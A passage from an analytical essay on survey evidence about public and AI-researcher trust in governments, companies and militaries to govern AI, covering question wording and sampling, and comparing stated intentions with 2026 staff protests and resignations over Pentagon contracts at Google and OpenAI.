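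Pew's repeated questions are better evidence of change. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both years.

Within those totals, there were large movements in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats and Democratic-leaning adults who lacked confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. People's answers about "the US government" seem to depend partly on who is running it, so the rating of 1.05 in 2018 probably also reflects the administration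 of the time. On companies, Democratic skepticism rose from 59% to 65% and Republican skepticism fell from 60% to 53%, leaving the total unchanged.

### How the form of the question changes the ranking

A 2025 poll by RAND, a US research organization, may seem to contradict the public's low rating of the UN. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents had to choose one of seven answers, and the most common choice was "None of the above." Among people who chose a type of organization, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, ahead of private firms and the US government.

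They did so even though 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. People who cared more about monitoring advanced AI were also more likely to favor international control. Each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%.

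The paper treats "none of the above" as having no opinion. People who distrusted every organization on the list could equally have chosen that answer, and the poll cannot separate the two groups. Its results therefore show which of the listed kinds of organization people preferred, but they are weaker evidence that Americans trust multinational bodies.

RAND's respondents were also judging a multinational partnership with no name or history. In 2018, the public rated "tech companies" above every individual company on the list, and a CERN-like body above the UN. The partnership may have benefited in the same way, because people could imagine one they liked.

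Single-choice questions also favor actors with committed supporters, even if many others distrust them, more than ratings do. Ratings favor actors that most people find acceptable. Suppose 100 people rate three bodies. The first gets 3 from 60 people and 0 from the other 40, so its mean is 1.8. The second gets 0 from those 60 and 3 from the other 40, for a mean of 1.2. The third gets 2 from everyone, so it has the highest mean, 2.0, but nobody would choose it as the one they trust most.

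The rankings also depend on which options each question listed. RAND did not offer the military or universities, so neither could come first. The 2018 question on managing AI also left them out, and its highest scores went to scientific organizations and the Partnership on AI, at 1.35 each. The military led only on the question about developing AI.

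## What the ratings measure, and how they relate to conduct

### Goodwill without competence

Theories of trust often separate capability, reliability and benevolence. Zhang and colleagues took every actor's power as given and tried to measure trust in its benevolence and integrity, so a trust rating is closest to a forecast of how good an actor's intentions would be if it had the power.

The question's wording implies that every actor has influence over AI, but not that it would use that influence skillfully. A researcher who expected the United Nations to mean well but write bad rules might answer 3 because of its motives, or 1 because its rules would harm the public. The survey cannot show how many people read the question each way. The high ratings for the UN and a CERN-like body are therefore not evidence that researchers thought either could govern AI well, or wanted either to govern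 it. The paper's conclusion obscures this when it describes trust in international organizations "to manage the development and use of AI". Of the two surveys, only the public poll asked about managing AI.

A spring 2020 survey of US industry staff shows that trust in an actor can differ widely from the responsibility people assign to it. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked 75 people whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. Intergovernmental organizations and the EU ranked above the US government, which only a minority trusted. But of the 62 people who answered a question about who should deal with the harmful consequences of new AI, nearly all named national governments, and they ranked governments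 as the most responsible. People can doubt a government's motives and still want it to do a job because it has the legal authority.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the most trusted bodies played a small role in AI. This may mean that policymakers were neglecting organizations that researchers would accept. But the small role may also have kept the ratings high, because these bodies had made few decisions about AI that anyone could resent. The CERN-like body was hypothetical, so it had made none. A real one would have to choose its members, its research and who could use the results, and each choice could lose it support.

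### Military work in the same survey

The low ratings for militaries might suggest that researchers would refuse to work for them. The same questionnaire provides a test. Each respondent saw two of three kinds of research and stated whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on it:

- lethal autonomous weapons for the country's military, meaning systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them
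- surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies
- logistics algorithms to improve the military's storage and transport.

| | Weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat or strongly support | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Would resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 2% |
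| People asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |

Supporters of military logistics work outnumbered opponents three to one, although the question mentioned moving weapons as well as food. Yet researchers' average trust ratings for their own militaries were below 1. These answers are compatible because the trust question was about broad military power over advanced AI, and a researcher could oppose that while supporting the single tool described in the logistics question.

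More trust in the military did not clearly go with more support for weapons work either. Industry respondents in the US seemed to trust the US military more than academics did, though few people answered. Across all countries, industry respondents averaged −1.29 for weapons work and academics −1.31, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). These figures only compare groups, and Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the individuals who trusted the military least were also the most opposed to working for it.

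People who opposed a kind of work then chose what they would do if their own organization took it up. Among the 225 opponents of weapons work who answered, 75% said they would avoid the project, 61% would sign a petition and 42% would resign or threaten to. The 31% in the table is the number who would resign or threaten to as a share of everyone who saw the weapons question, so it is accurate only if nobody else would do the same.

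These are stated intentions, which respondents could express without giving anything up. The option also combined leaving a job with threatening to leave. Most respondents worked in universities, where they may never have expected to face the choice. At Google in 2018, the known resignations over Project Maven equaled about 0.3% of the number of signatures on the letter against it. That figure does not directly test the 31%, because Maven was a video-analysis project and Google's retreat meant other employees did not have to decide whether to leave.

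The survey also asked about Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract, which 59% of respondents supported and fewer than 10% opposed. The question mentioned employees' ethical concerns but gave no argument for the contract, which may have raised support for the decision. Each one-point increase in opposition to weapons work, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.47-point increase in support for the decision, also on a five-point scale. Even respondents who were neutral about weapons work leaned slightly toward supporting the decision, at about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is neutral.

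### Surveys of industry staff and software engineers

Two later surveys seem to show that AI workers were much friendlier to the Pentagon. For the CSET survey, Aiken and colleagues used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six US metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% felt neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

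The purpose of the work mattered here too. Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned each of 118 respondents one of five hypothetical contracts. Of those shown a US disaster-relief project to predict extreme weather, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those shown a project on augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers. Each group had only about 20 people, so these percentages are rough, but average willingness was significantly higher for the humanitarian projects than for the battlefield ones.

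Only a minority of the CSET respondents who answered the trust question trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest. Aiken and colleagues describe the levels of trust as similar to those in the 2019 researcher survey. Low trust in the military and openness to Pentagon work therefore appeared in the same sample, which is better evidence that they are compatible than any comparison between surveys.

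The second survey, RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, covered software engineers and other technical staff at technology companies and defense contractors. RAND received 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021, according to Executive Gov (2022). In a comparison of the two surveys, CSET reports that most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision. That is close to the 74% of researchers who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons in 2019. Nearly 90% of RAND's respondents thought force would be justified to defend the US and its NATO allies, so their discomfort did not come from a general objection to military force.

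Wording probably explains much of the apparent disagreement with the 2019 survey. CSET's main question covered any project with Pentagon money, including basic research, and did not mention weapons. When the 2019 survey asked about logistics, 44% were in support, 36% were neutral and 14% were opposed, which is similar to CSET's results. The questions also differed in whose conduct they covered. CSET asked people how they felt about doing the work themselves, RAND asked how comfortable they were with a use of AI, and the 2019 survey asked whether other researchers should do the work.

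The two surveys also sampled different populations. CSET's respondents all worked for US-based companies, and just over half had worked for an organization with Pentagon contracts. People with that experience were more positive about Pentagon work. Most of the 2019 respondents worked in academia, and many lived outside the US. Those with US undergraduate degrees averaged 0.77 on logistics, compared with 0.46 for all respondents, so nationality may explain part of the difference between the surveys. However, they were almost as opposed on weapons as everyone else.

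Employment in industry explains less. In the 2019 survey, academics and industry respondents answered almost identically on weapons and logistics. On surveillance, industry respondents were more opposed (−0.54 compared with −0.19), a gap of about two standard errors.

Nonresponse is a separate problem from wording and population. The 2019 survey had a response rate of 17%, compared with 1.1% for RAND's survey and about 4% for CSET's by its authors' count, although CSET's later comparison gives 1.4%. Aiken and colleagues removed references to defense and national security from some invitations and found no discernible effect on responses, which is mildly reassuring. Two offices of the U.S. Department of Defense funded RAND's survey, according to the department's filing *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Engineers hostile to the military may have been less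 willing to take part if they knew this.

### What staff did in 2026

In 2026, staff at AI companies faced a real decision about military work. The Pentagon wanted to use the US AI company Anthropic's models for "all lawful use", but Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused the terms, the government canceled its contracts with the company and labeled it a supply-chain risk, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

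Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter urging their employers to keep the same limits. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes its objection to "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The letter had more than 200 signatures on February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned.

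In April, Google staff sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. The organizers described the signers as hundreds of AI researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan, but Google went ahead with the deal.

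Several people then left. Alex Turner, a research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, describes his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June (Collins 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*), and the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

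Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026). Liguori had lost confidence that Google followed its stated values. Google responded that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns. Kirsch's and Liguori's complaints were about Google as well as the military, so they cannot be read as distrust of the Pentagon alone.

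The February letter fits the 2019 answers well, because it objected to particular uses of AI and left room for other military work. Anthropic had been negotiating a Pentagon contract. The April letter went further and opposed all classified work, which could include logistics.

The number of people who acted is harder to compare with the survey. In 2019, 45% of those who saw the weapons question said they would sign a petition, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. At Google in 2026, about 1,000 people signed, and only a few are publicly known to have left over the deal. But private threats to resign leave no public record, and the agreement was not specifically for weapons. It included a statement that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, although experts told Nolan that this did not bind the Pentagon.

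The signatures also do not show what share of AI researchers objected. Some Google employees did not know about the April letter, and others may have agreed with it but not signed because they feared for their careers. The February signers could have had any job at either company. The letters and resignations show that some AI staff were willing to act on objections like those in the 2019 survey, but they cannot be used to produce new trust ratings or update the old ones.

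### Changes in the companies since 2019

Company ratings go out of date quickly because a company can change its owners, legal form or policies while keeping its name. OpenAI had already announced its capped-profit structure when researchers rated it in 2019. In October 2025, it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns, but the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The ratings predate both this conversion and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

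Respondents rated DeepMind and Google separately in 2019. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, one of its own research teams, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models covered by Google's Pentagon agreement. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues felt the agreement clashed with DeepMind's values. The two 2019 ratings were almost the same, but averaging them would not produce a rating of the merged organization, and neither group of respondents could have taken its military commitments into account.

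Anthropic has no rating from 2019 because it did not exist. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021.
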